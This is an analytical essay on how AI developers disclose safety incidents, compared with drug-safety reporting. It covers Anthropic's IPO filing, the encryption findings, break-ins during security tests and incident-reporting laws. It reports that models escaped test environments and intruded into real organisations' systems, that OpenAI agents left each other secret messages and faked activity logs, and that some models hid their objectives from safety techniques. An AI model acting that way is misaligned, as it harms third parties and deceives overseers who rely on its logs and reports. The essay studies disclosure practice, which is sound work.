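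Harms are also harder to trace to an AI model than to a drug. A patient with liver failure usually knows what she took, and her doctor can tell the FDA, but the victim of a fraudulent email can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one. Other harms build up so gradually that there is no incident to report. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, gives the example of a Polish doctor whose skills had eroded from overreliance on an algorithm.

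This makes silence safer for the developer, but detection can still be fast. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can record what customers ask and what the model does. No drug company can watch its patients that closely. Outsiders do sometimes trace the harm. In 2026, Philadelphia police officials said that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

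### When the danger is a selling point

On 30 November 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Rumours were already spreading that an AI lab had found a way to break widely used encryption. If true, this would have been one of the most alarming capability findings by any developer. Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% that day, while the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

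Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, thought the rumours were the most important of many causes of the stock's rise. Wired had reported that the work more likely concerned lattice cryptography, one basis for post-quantum encryption, which proved correct. Tangermann suspected that investors didn't much care about the distinction.

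One day's rise is poor evidence. It was only the shares' seventh day of trading, so the method of Singh and colleagues, which needs a year of earlier prices, couldn't be used. On 24 November the shares had fallen to $76, nearly 12% below the previous close, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that the cause wasn't clear. The 16% rise could also have had no obvious cause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published a proposal for federal oversight of AI on the 30th, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) had earlier paired the day's rise with that proposal instead.

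The direction still makes sense, because a model that finds flaws in encryption that people missed for decades can probably do other difficult work that customers will pay for. A dangerous-capability finding is more like proof that a drug works than like a side effect, and drug companies publish such proof fairly promptly. The risk is that companies exaggerate these findings, as Clovis did when it overstated its cancer drug's response rate. The website The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk was for years an easy way for Anthropic to stand out from its competitors.

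A finding that a model acted outside its limits, or that its safeguards failed, is much closer to a drug's side effect. It suggests that customers can't rely on the product, which gives them no reason to pay more for it. If the drug evidence applies to AI developers, it suggests they will report these findings later and in less detail than findings about what the model can do.

Share prices are little help in testing this. Anthropic was still unlisted when it disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, so it had no daily share price that could react. Alphabet's shares fell almost 8% on 8 February 2023, after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard getting a fact about a telescope wrong. But the mistake was embarrassing rather than dangerous, and investors may have been worried mainly about Alphabet losing to Microsoft, which had presented its own chatbot the day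 before. Capability announcements can also move other companies' shares. When Anthropic launched a tool for finding security flaws in software in February 2026, shares in the security company CrowdStrike fell about 8%.

### Ninety pages of warnings

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The public could first read a prospectus on 26 October, 24 days before the shares began trading. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages concerned risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The risk section had 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

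Much of this concerned competition, lawsuits and the company's dispute with the Pentagon, but some warnings described things that had already happened. According to ABC News, Anthropic said that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Disclosing that this has already happened matters legally, because Alphabet got into trouble for describing its risks as unchanged after it had found a flaw.

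Other warnings concerned Anthropic's ability to notice problems. Its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The models had also got better at hiding their objectives from some safety techniques. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure how well the models are aligned "may decline as a result", which means its detection lag might grow. Drug companies have probably never had to give investors a similar warning, because drugs don't learn to evade safety tests.

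Before the filing, Ervine (2026) wrote in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* that risk factors are meant to describe what makes an investment risky and to protect the company against lawsuits. They don't promise that the company will do anything about the risk. A sentence saying that the "most capable models" can help with weapons needn't name the model, the test or the date, so readers can't use it to calculate a disclosure lag. Ervine also asked who could sue if AI wiped out humanity. Shareholder lawsuits deter companies only from harms after which there would still be courts, shareholders to sue and a company able to pay damages.

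Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, also complains that the prospectus covers how AI could harm shareholders but not how it could harm anyone else. By his reading, it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. Anthropic did warn investors that its own statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would have to state who checks the AI and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. He has an interest in the idea because he built the register of AI harms that he recommends as a starting point, but the gap he describes is the one between what matters to an investor and what matters to a doctor.

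Most reporters found the warnings extreme, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found them too mild. He wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic's other statements support him. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, whereas the prospectus says that "concerns have been raised". But a prospectus has to pass legal review, and a chief executive's personal guess doesn't belong in one as a fact about the company.

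Anthropic had already published most of these warnings. Listing made the company repeat them in a document that carries legal liability, but the company doesn't seem to have disclosed many new findings as a result.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes an unusual defence against shareholder pressure. A company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Outside shareholders therefore can't easily dismiss managers for reporting bad news, and fear of dismissal seems to explain some of the delay at other companies. But founders and staff own shares too, so they would still lose money if the price fell. Mowshowitz doubts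 that the trust will act as a safety body.

By his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company but wouldn't slow down by itself. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He did so in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay containing his proposal for federal oversight, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had been listed for 11 days when it disclosed the delay, which could help its competitors. The shares rose that day, but because of the encryption rumours, we can't tell what investors thought of the delay. Announcing caution is easier for a company than announcing failure, so we can infer little from this about how Anthropic would handle a bad finding.

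### A letter to SpaceX's investors

Safety advocates have begun to address investors directly. Shortly before SpaceX filed its prospectus, two former OpenAI employees and several nonprofits published a letter warning of "unpriced risks" at xAI, the AI developer SpaceX had bought. According to WIRED, they asked SpaceX to say whether xAI would keep developing frontier models and, if so, to publish a safety and governance plan.

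The letter described how xAI's chatbot, Grok, had brought up "white genocide" unprompted and generated thousands of sexualised images of women and children. At least 37 US attorneys general had written to xAI about the images. The letter also cited a newspaper report that only two or three people at xAI worked on safety as of January. Page Hedley, one of the former employees, told WIRED that xAI's practices were the worst among frontier developers "nearly across the board". The letter acknowledged some improvements, including a wider agreement to let the government test models before release. SpaceX and xAI didn't immediately respond to WIRED.

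SpaceX's share sale in June was a success anyway. Investors may have thought the risks were small relative to the value of the rockets, just as an incident might not be material at Alphabet. They had also been able to see Grok's worst outputs for months, because users posted them on Musk's social network. The letter could draw only on what outsiders already knew, so it couldn't include test results that only xAI had.

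### Findings too dangerous to publish

Publishing an AI safety finding can help someone cause harm, which gives developers a reason for silence that drug companies almost never have. For example, an account of how to break a common form of encryption gives readers instructions for doing it, while a report of liver failure in a drug trial doesn't help anyone cause liver failure.

On Saturday 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and weren't publishing their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the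 government's post-quantum standards.

The case for withholding the methods is strong here. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no single software update can remove them, and organisations have to move to different encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years on the move and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods before then would help attackers more than defenders, since defenders can switch without knowing exactly what is wrong, just as a doctor can stop prescribing a drug before anyone knows how it damages the liver.

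A doctor needs to know which drug a safety warning concerns, but The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the companies named no affected algorithm. Bitcoin owners, for example, can't tell from the statement whether the kind of mathematics that protects their coins is affected. Official warnings on 2 December didn't make clear how worried people should be. The National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement it issued with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's encryption fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

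The companies also declined to publish exact discovery timelines, which is harder to defend than keeping the methods secret. A timeline might help a rival or a foreign government judge how difficult the discovery was, but without one, outsiders can't verify the word "promptly". The statement dates the work only to "recent months", so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made its discovery before or after it sold shares on 19 November, or whether the prospectus should have included the finding.

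Developers can also use security as an excuse. Like drug companies, they would have commercial reasons to keep their methods from each other even if the methods were harmless. In this case the developers did tell the government, and publishing would clearly be risky. But a developer with a more embarrassing finding, such as a safeguard that anyone can switch off with the right sentence, could give the same explanation, and it would be partly true.

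Security researchers customarily handle this problem by telling the maker of faulty software privately, then publishing after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the maker is ready. Ninety days would be too short to replace encryption across the internet, but a later deadline would still limit the delay. The joint statement sets no deadline. The government presumably knows when it received each company's report, but, like the FDA with a doctor's letter, it may have to rely on the company's own account of when it first knew.

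## How four AI companies disclosed break-ins during testing in 2026

In the spring of 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. The same contractor ran the tests, and the same mistake let the models out of the test environment. All four companies learned of the break-ins within about a week of each other, at the end of July. Only Meta and Google were publicly listed at the time. Listed and unlisted companies rarely get the same kind of bad news from the same source at the same time, so this is probably about as fair a comparison as real events will provide.

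### The same mistake at all four

The contractor, Irregular, is a startup with offices in Israel and the US, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It tests models for security risks before their developers release them. In a typical exercise, a model must find a secret hidden on an invented company's network. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers gave one invented company the same name as a real website, and that the test machines could reach the internet. A few models attacked the real site because they mistook it for part of the exercise. Irregular says this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which helps explain why nobody noticed.

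On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test OpenAI was running itself and had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. That news prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found six runs, about one in 23,500, in which its model Claude had got into the real systems of three organisations.

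Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and says neither had known about the open internet connection before the search. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. It says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, so Meta and Google presumably heard between 27 and 31 July.

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face therefore led, through Anthropic and Irregular, to the discovery of break-ins at all four companies, including OpenAI. This seems to have been the same effect that may lead drug companies to find cases they had missed after a competitor reports a liver injury.

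### Who spoke, and who asked first

| Company | When the break-ins happened | Company learned | Company told those affected | Company told the public | What prompted the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (unlisted) | April to June | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Its own search |
| OpenAI (unlisted) | May | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August | Irregular's notice |
| Meta (listed) | May | 27–31 July | No date given | 5 August | A report in The Information |
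| Google (listed) | May | 27–31 July | No date given | 18 September | Questions from The Wall Street Journal |

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places the incidents in May, and the dates for OpenAI and Meta come from it. Anthropic's earliest case, however, was in April.

Anthropic gave the fullest account. In its most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. By 30 July Anthropic had contacted two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, and was still trying to reach the third.

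OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website and then used credentials it found to operate the site. In the same post, OpenAI described a second incident, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported to it the day before. AISI published its own account on 4 August, so OpenAI would have faced bad news about testing that day whatever it did. OpenAI bundled the website incident, the Irregular case, into the same post, though perhaps only for convenience.

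Meta confirmed its incident only after journalists had learned of it. The blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, credits The Information with breaking the story. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) covered both The Information's report and Meta's confirmation on Wednesday 5 August. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, dates The Information's report to the next day, Thursday, which can't be right if Reuters cited it on Wednesday.

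Meta had known about the break-in for five to nine days. It told Osmonbekov that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective once it had all the facts. It had also launched a coding agent that Wednesday, which would have made it awkward to disclose the same day that one of its models had hacked somebody. Meta might have announced the break-in on its own a week later, but because The Information reported it first, nobody outside the company can know.

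Google confirmed its break-ins on Friday 18 September, when The Wall Street Journal was about to report them. In May, its model Gemini had broken into the systems of three companies, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository, according to Sabin's *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (2026). Google's announcement came seven weeks after Anthropic's.

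### How long each company took

The companies mostly gave months instead of exact dates for the break-ins, so the detection lags below are ranges.

| Company | Detection lag | Disclosure lag to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85 to 114 days for the earliest case | 6 days |
| OpenAI | 59 to 89 days | 6 days |
| Meta | 57 to 91 days | 5 to 9 days |
| Google | 57 to 91 days | 49 to 53 days |

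Anthropic took three days to notify the two affected organisations it could reach, and OpenAI took at most six days to notify those affected. Google and Meta gave no dates. Irregular says it made sure the affected parties knew, but it gives no dates either.

Most of the delay came before the companies knew they had anything to disclose. Anthropic took at least 14 times as long to notice its earliest case as to publish it. Even Google took longer to notice its break-ins than to disclose them. A rule that shortened only the time between discovery and disclosure would have saved a few days at three of the four companies. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps others manage software flaws, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the developers weren't monitoring their models in real time.

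Faster detection was possible. AISI began its tests on 25 July, and its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it and published its report seven days later. These break-out attempts may have been easier to spot than Irregular's, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and they acted conspicuously, for example by emailing real software developers under false names. AISI has no share price and no product to sell, yet it took about as long to publish as Anthropic and OpenAI did, so a week may be how long it takes to investigate and write up such an incident.

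### Google's reason for saying nothing

Google said it didn't think the hacks warranted public disclosure, because Gemini didn't harm the companies and ended each intrusion as soon as it determined the system was real. Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said the company had made sure the three organisations knew about the intrusions, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Gemini accessed three companies in first known Google AI breakout*.

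This position is reasonable as far as the victims are concerned. The owners of the three systems most needed a warning, and if Google warned them promptly, a press release would not have protected anyone else. The public had also known about the fault in Irregular's tests since 30 July.

But Google was assessing its own incident. Until it disclosed what had happened, outsiders could not ask whether the model had really stopped at once or whether the three companies agreed that they had suffered no harm. Willison's joke that Gemini had "finally caught up on Felony Bench" has a serious point, because breaking into a computer can be a crime even if the intruder takes nothing.

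Google's threshold also looks high compared with what Anthropic disclosed. In one of Anthropic's three cases, an unreleased research model identified its target as real and stopped without being told to. Anthropic still published the case and said that the model had gone further before stopping than the company would have liked.

Outsiders could also have learned something useful from Google's cases. Irregular had accidentally tested how several developers' models behaved when they might attack a real organisation by mistake. Anthropic's oldest model in the July cases, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it was in a real system and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was not. Anthropic's newest model stopped, and so did Gemini. Anthropic thought its own results were consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that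 three cases were too few to be sure. Google's three cases would have added to that evidence, and they reflected fairly well on Google. Adkins said the events showed how important it is to train powerful models to act responsibly, which seems to be a reason to publish them.

Silence also made the incidents harder to interpret. Constantin argues that four developers separately losing control of their models would show something about what AI can do, whereas one badly configured test would show a problem with managing a supplier. Readers couldn't tell which had happened until they knew how many of Irregular's customers had the problem.

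Google's silence in early August is a little odd, because three competitors had just admitted to much the same thing and, according to the clustering theory, bad news should have done the least damage then. Google may have expected that nobody would find out, but its break-ins later made headlines on their own.

### The contractor that knew about all four

Irregular knew from late July that Google was affected. In early August, The Record asked whether any customers besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. Irregular replied that it was still investigating and couldn't go into further details (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

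In mid-August Irregular published its own account, which it said it had timed to follow "public comments from all relevant customers". Google didn't comment publicly for another month, but a reader would naturally have concluded that every affected customer had already come forward. Perhaps Irregular didn't count Google as relevant because the report dealt mainly with one scenario, but an Irregular spokesperson later said that Gemini's break-ins involved the same issue.

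Security experts criticised the report without knowing about the Google cases. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the report gave no total number of incidents. Irregular argued that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they had one cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He also complained that the report had no dates and that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The hidden Google cases support his criticism, because a count of incidents and customers would have shown readers that one developer was missing.

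Irregular is an outside tester, but the developers are its customers, so it is less independent than the French doctor who raised the alarm about Mediator. It said it had waited out of respect for its customers' disclosure processes. A contractor can catch problems that a developer misses, but it will probably leave it to the developer to tell the public.

### OpenAI's slower disclosures

On the Irregular case alone, OpenAI looks prompt. Its record over the whole summer is much less tidy.

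The attack on Hugging Face lasted five days and ended on 13 July. OpenAI said its models had been trying to get the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI published its account on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. According to a letter to Anthropic from Greg Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, OpenAI later acknowledged that in late May one of its teams had noticed the models communicating with each other without permission, and that nobody had escalated it. The team had seen this warning sign more than five weeks before the attack began and at least seven weeks before OpenAI published its account.

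It is hard to say whether these weeks should count towards OpenAI's disclosure lag. Nobody had broken into Hugging Face in May, so OpenAI wasn't concealing a break-in, but one of its teams had already noticed the models communicating without authorisation. For medical devices, the FDA treats a manufacturer as aware of a harm as soon as any employee is. If the lag for the unauthorised communication is measured from when that team noticed it, it was about as long as Google's.

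OpenAI eventually explained much of the incident, in a talk at a security conference on 5 August and a full technical report on 26 August. Casar wrote that the company also quarantined the model and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards.

Outsiders uncovered the next incidents. In September, four researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages through public wikis while working on a research task. About a week later, three of the four, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. Willison's summary dates the attack to May, so the public learned of it three to five months later. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found edits by what it called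 "rogue" OpenAI agents, as well as failed attempts to exploit one of its tools. The edits seem to have started on 12 May.

If OpenAI knew about the RubyGems attack in May, it kept quiet for at least about twice as long as Google did. If it learned of the attack only when the researchers told it, then it had failed to detect the attack itself. Either way, the researchers found the evidence on systems that OpenAI didn't control.

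### What Anthropic found later

Anthropic's July search was also incomplete. It missed a batch of transcripts that the company found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that was to review the incidents. The transcripts recorded a fourth break-in, from January, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained administrator-level access to a third party's system, changed account settings and read one person's private information. Anthropic found this case less worrying than the others, largely because the model had repeatedly tried to abandon the task but a flaw in the test had prevented it from stopping.

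The detection lag was at least six months, longer than for any of the break-ins found in July. The disclosure lag is unclear. Casar still wrote of three incidents on 2 September, so Anthropic apparently hadn't announced the fourth by then. Unless Anthropic found the case in the last few days of August, it took longer to publish than it had in July. It may have wanted to finish checking the new batch first, which would be sensible since it had already missed this case once.

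Two more cases became public in October. One was the false tip in a homicide investigation in July, which Philadelphia police attributed to an Anthropic model. If Anthropic knew about the tip that month, it kept quiet for at least two months, longer than Google did about its break-ins. If it learned of the tip from the police or reporters, the delay before disclosure could have been close to zero.

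The other case involved the US State Department. On Friday 9 October, Anthropic described further activity by its agents in a blog post but didn't name the websites. Willison quotes a New York Times report in which two people with knowledge of the incidents identified the department. Claude had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the department's website, and the department hadn't processed any. Anthropic had disclosed the behaviour but left out the detail that made it newsworthy, much as a drug company might announce a rejection without giving the FDA's main reason. It may have had a good motive, since it had also withheld the names of the organisations in its July cases to protect them.

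The coming share sale may have prompted the post. Anthropic's prospectus became public 17 days after the post, and buyers of the new shares could sue over any incident the prospectus wrongly left out, so the company had good reason to search its records and publish what it found. The post may equally have resulted from a review that had been going on since July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, had already promised an in-depth analysis.

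### Questions from Congress

Politicians put many of their questions to the companies that had already disclosed something. Casar and colleagues wrote to Anthropic on 10 August, eleven days after its announcement, and Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar sent a second letter on 2 September, calling the reply insufficient and complaining that Anthropic had released no logs and hadn't fully answered most of the questions.

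Several of the unanswered questions concern the two lags. Casar asked how many times in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised limits, and whether the company had told anyone. He also asked what rules determine when staff must escalate an incident to management or report it to the government, and whether anybody at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unexpected network traffic before 23 July. If anyone had, part of Anthropic's detection lag would count as disclosure lag instead, as happened with OpenAI's team in May.

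Casar also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, which they were not. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August, but the published dates don't show whether that was before or after it replied on the 24th.

In the summer, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach. On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation with a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Hawley asked Altman 16 questions. By then, members of both parties were asking for information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*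 (2026).

Nobody in Congress could put such questions to Google in August because nobody there knew it had an incident to explain, so its silence spared it at least the first round of questions. Any developer deciding whether to publish its next incident will have noticed that Anthropic's relatively full account brought a list of demands and a public rebuke. Anthropic partly deserved the rebuke because it had left important questions open, but a company that discloses nothing answers even fewer questions and avoids criticism until someone finds out.

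### What four companies can show

The two unlisted companies announced their Irregular cases first, without waiting for journalists, while the two listed companies spoke only after reporters had the story. We would expect this pattern if stock markets delayed bad news.

Chance could also easily produce this pattern. There are six ways to choose which two of four companies come last, so if listing had no effect, the two listed companies would still come last one time in six. The lags don't separate the groups either, because Meta may have taken as little as five days, which would make it the fastest of the four. The apparent difference between listed and unlisted companies therefore depends almost entirely on Google.

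Google also had the least to disclose, by its own account. The Anthropic cases included stolen credentials and malicious software running on other people's machines. OpenAI's model took control of a website, and Meta's altered the internal environment of the company it broke into, according to The Information's sources. Gemini apparently gained access and went no further. If companies publish serious incidents and keep minor ones to themselves, Google would have disclosed last regardless of who owned its shares. This is nearly the reverse of the usual worry that companies hide their worst findings longest.

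Concern about the share price is a weak explanation for Google's silence. Three brief intrusions during a test would hardly have moved the shares of Alphabet, which has a huge advertising business. Anthropic and OpenAI depend far more on customers trusting their models. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded that trust and would cause the developers problems with business customers. If fear of losing money were the main reason for silence, those two companies should have been the quietest. Perhaps the incident was too small to matter to Google's business, so no executive felt much need to disclose it before others reported it.

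Anthropic and OpenAI are also poor examples of companies free from stock market pressure, because both had filed draft papers for a listing by July. Their lawyers were therefore thinking about what future shareholders might sue over, and an incident that surfaced during a share sale would have been far more damaging than one already made public. But the coming listings could also have tempted both companies to delay disclosure to protect their share price. The speed of their announcements in July suggests that the reasons to disclose early outweighed the temptation to delay, or that neither mattered much.

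OpenAI had another reason to disclose quickly. It had admitted to the Hugging Face breach by 29 July, and Anthropic publicly named Irregular on 30 July. Reporters were bound to ask Irregular's other customers whether they had been affected, and OpenAI was the obvious one to ask first.

Disclosure times varied at least as much within a single company as between the groups. OpenAI took six days to disclose the Irregular case, but outside researchers had to reveal the RubyGems attack months after it happened. Anthropic took six days in July and probably longer for its fourth case. At both companies, few outsiders knew to ask about the slower case.

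Anthropic's listing on 19 November makes it possible to compare how quickly it discloses break-ins before and after its shares trade publicly. But a change at one company would prove little about the effect of listing, because Anthropic has also expanded its monitoring since July and new reporting laws take effect in January. It would be more informative if Anthropic published the date an employee first noticed each incident.

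## AI incident-reporting laws compared with the medical ones

Three US states and the European Union now have rules that require AI developers to report incidents to a government. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's rules are in its AI Act, and a code of practice explains how developers can comply. The expert report that preceded SB 53 suggested that California could set up a public registry of AI incidents like those for aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. The legislature instead made the reports confidential.

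### The duties side by side

The California, New York and Illinois laws share one definition of a critical safety incident and differ mainly in how quickly developers must report one. California gives them 15 days from discovering the incident, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal website. New York allows 72 hours, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, and so does Illinois, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

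The EU's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta declined, so it has to show another way that it complies with the act.

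| Rule | What it covers | Who receives it | Deadline | Can the public read it? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No, only a yearly anonymised summary | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, only a yearly anonymised summary | $1 million, then $3 million |
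| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | No, only a yearly anonymised summary | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incidents | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Not routinely | 3% of yearly sales |
| Results posting | Most trials after phase 1, good or bad | ClinicalTrials.gov | Usually 1 year | Yes | $10,000 a day |
| Expedited reports | Serious, unexpected harms | FDA | 15 days, or 7 for deaths and life-threatening harms in trials | Yes, for drugs on sale | Loss of the drug's approval |
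| FDA rejection letters | The FDA's reasons | Everyone, when the FDA publishes them | Promptly, but with long pauses | Yes, with redactions | None, since the FDA does the publishing |

The 72-hour deadline for AI incidents is shorter than any of the drug deadlines. But drug companies have to report far more kinds of events, and outsiders can read much of what the companies report.

The state penalties are also small. The fines in California and New York apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a developer's yearly revenue. The EU's maximum fine is 15 times that percentage. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report incidents, but they don't face the state fines.

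### The Hugging Face breach under California's law

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California Assembly background paper for a hearing on 10 August, quotes a news report that the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. At the hearing, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

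SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident (its definitions are also on Counsel Stack). One is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, if the access results in death or bodily injury. The breach injured nobody, so it doesn't qualify.

Another kind of reportable incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. OpenAI's models apparently did the last two, but the damage was far below the required scale.

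Losing control of a model also counts, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI arguably lost control of its models, but again nobody was hurt.

That leaves deception, the only category that doesn't require harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied the category's three conditions to the breach soon after OpenAI disclosed it.

One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research organisation METR published an independent report on the breach. According to Mission Local's account of the report, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined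 the attack. With this evidence, the condition now looks much easier to meet.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. Their reading fits the wording better because OpenAI designed the test to see how well its models could hack, and nothing suggests that it was trying to get them to deceive OpenAI.

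Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to satisfy, because a breach with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths. One could reply that the models did exactly what the definition of catastrophic risk describes, and that only luck or a lack of interest limited the damage. The law doesn't specify how large the increase must be.

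Snow gave his opinion roughly two weeks before METR's report came out, so the state may have judged the breach without knowing about the faked logs. That evidence might have given OpenAI a new reason to file a report. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one, because such reports are confidential.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the legislature didn't mean SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is a fair reading of the law. The Assembly's background paper doesn't mention the deception category, and describes the duty as covering only death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Mission Local, the law didn't cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, his earlier and stronger bill, would have covered the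 OpenAI breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

### Reporting a fact or a conclusion

A company deciding whether to send an expedited report about a drug on sale mainly has to check how badly the patient was hurt and whether the label mentions the harm. An AI developer has to decide whether its model deceived it and whether the deception made a catastrophe more likely. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can answer such questions without the kind of information a report is supposed to provide.

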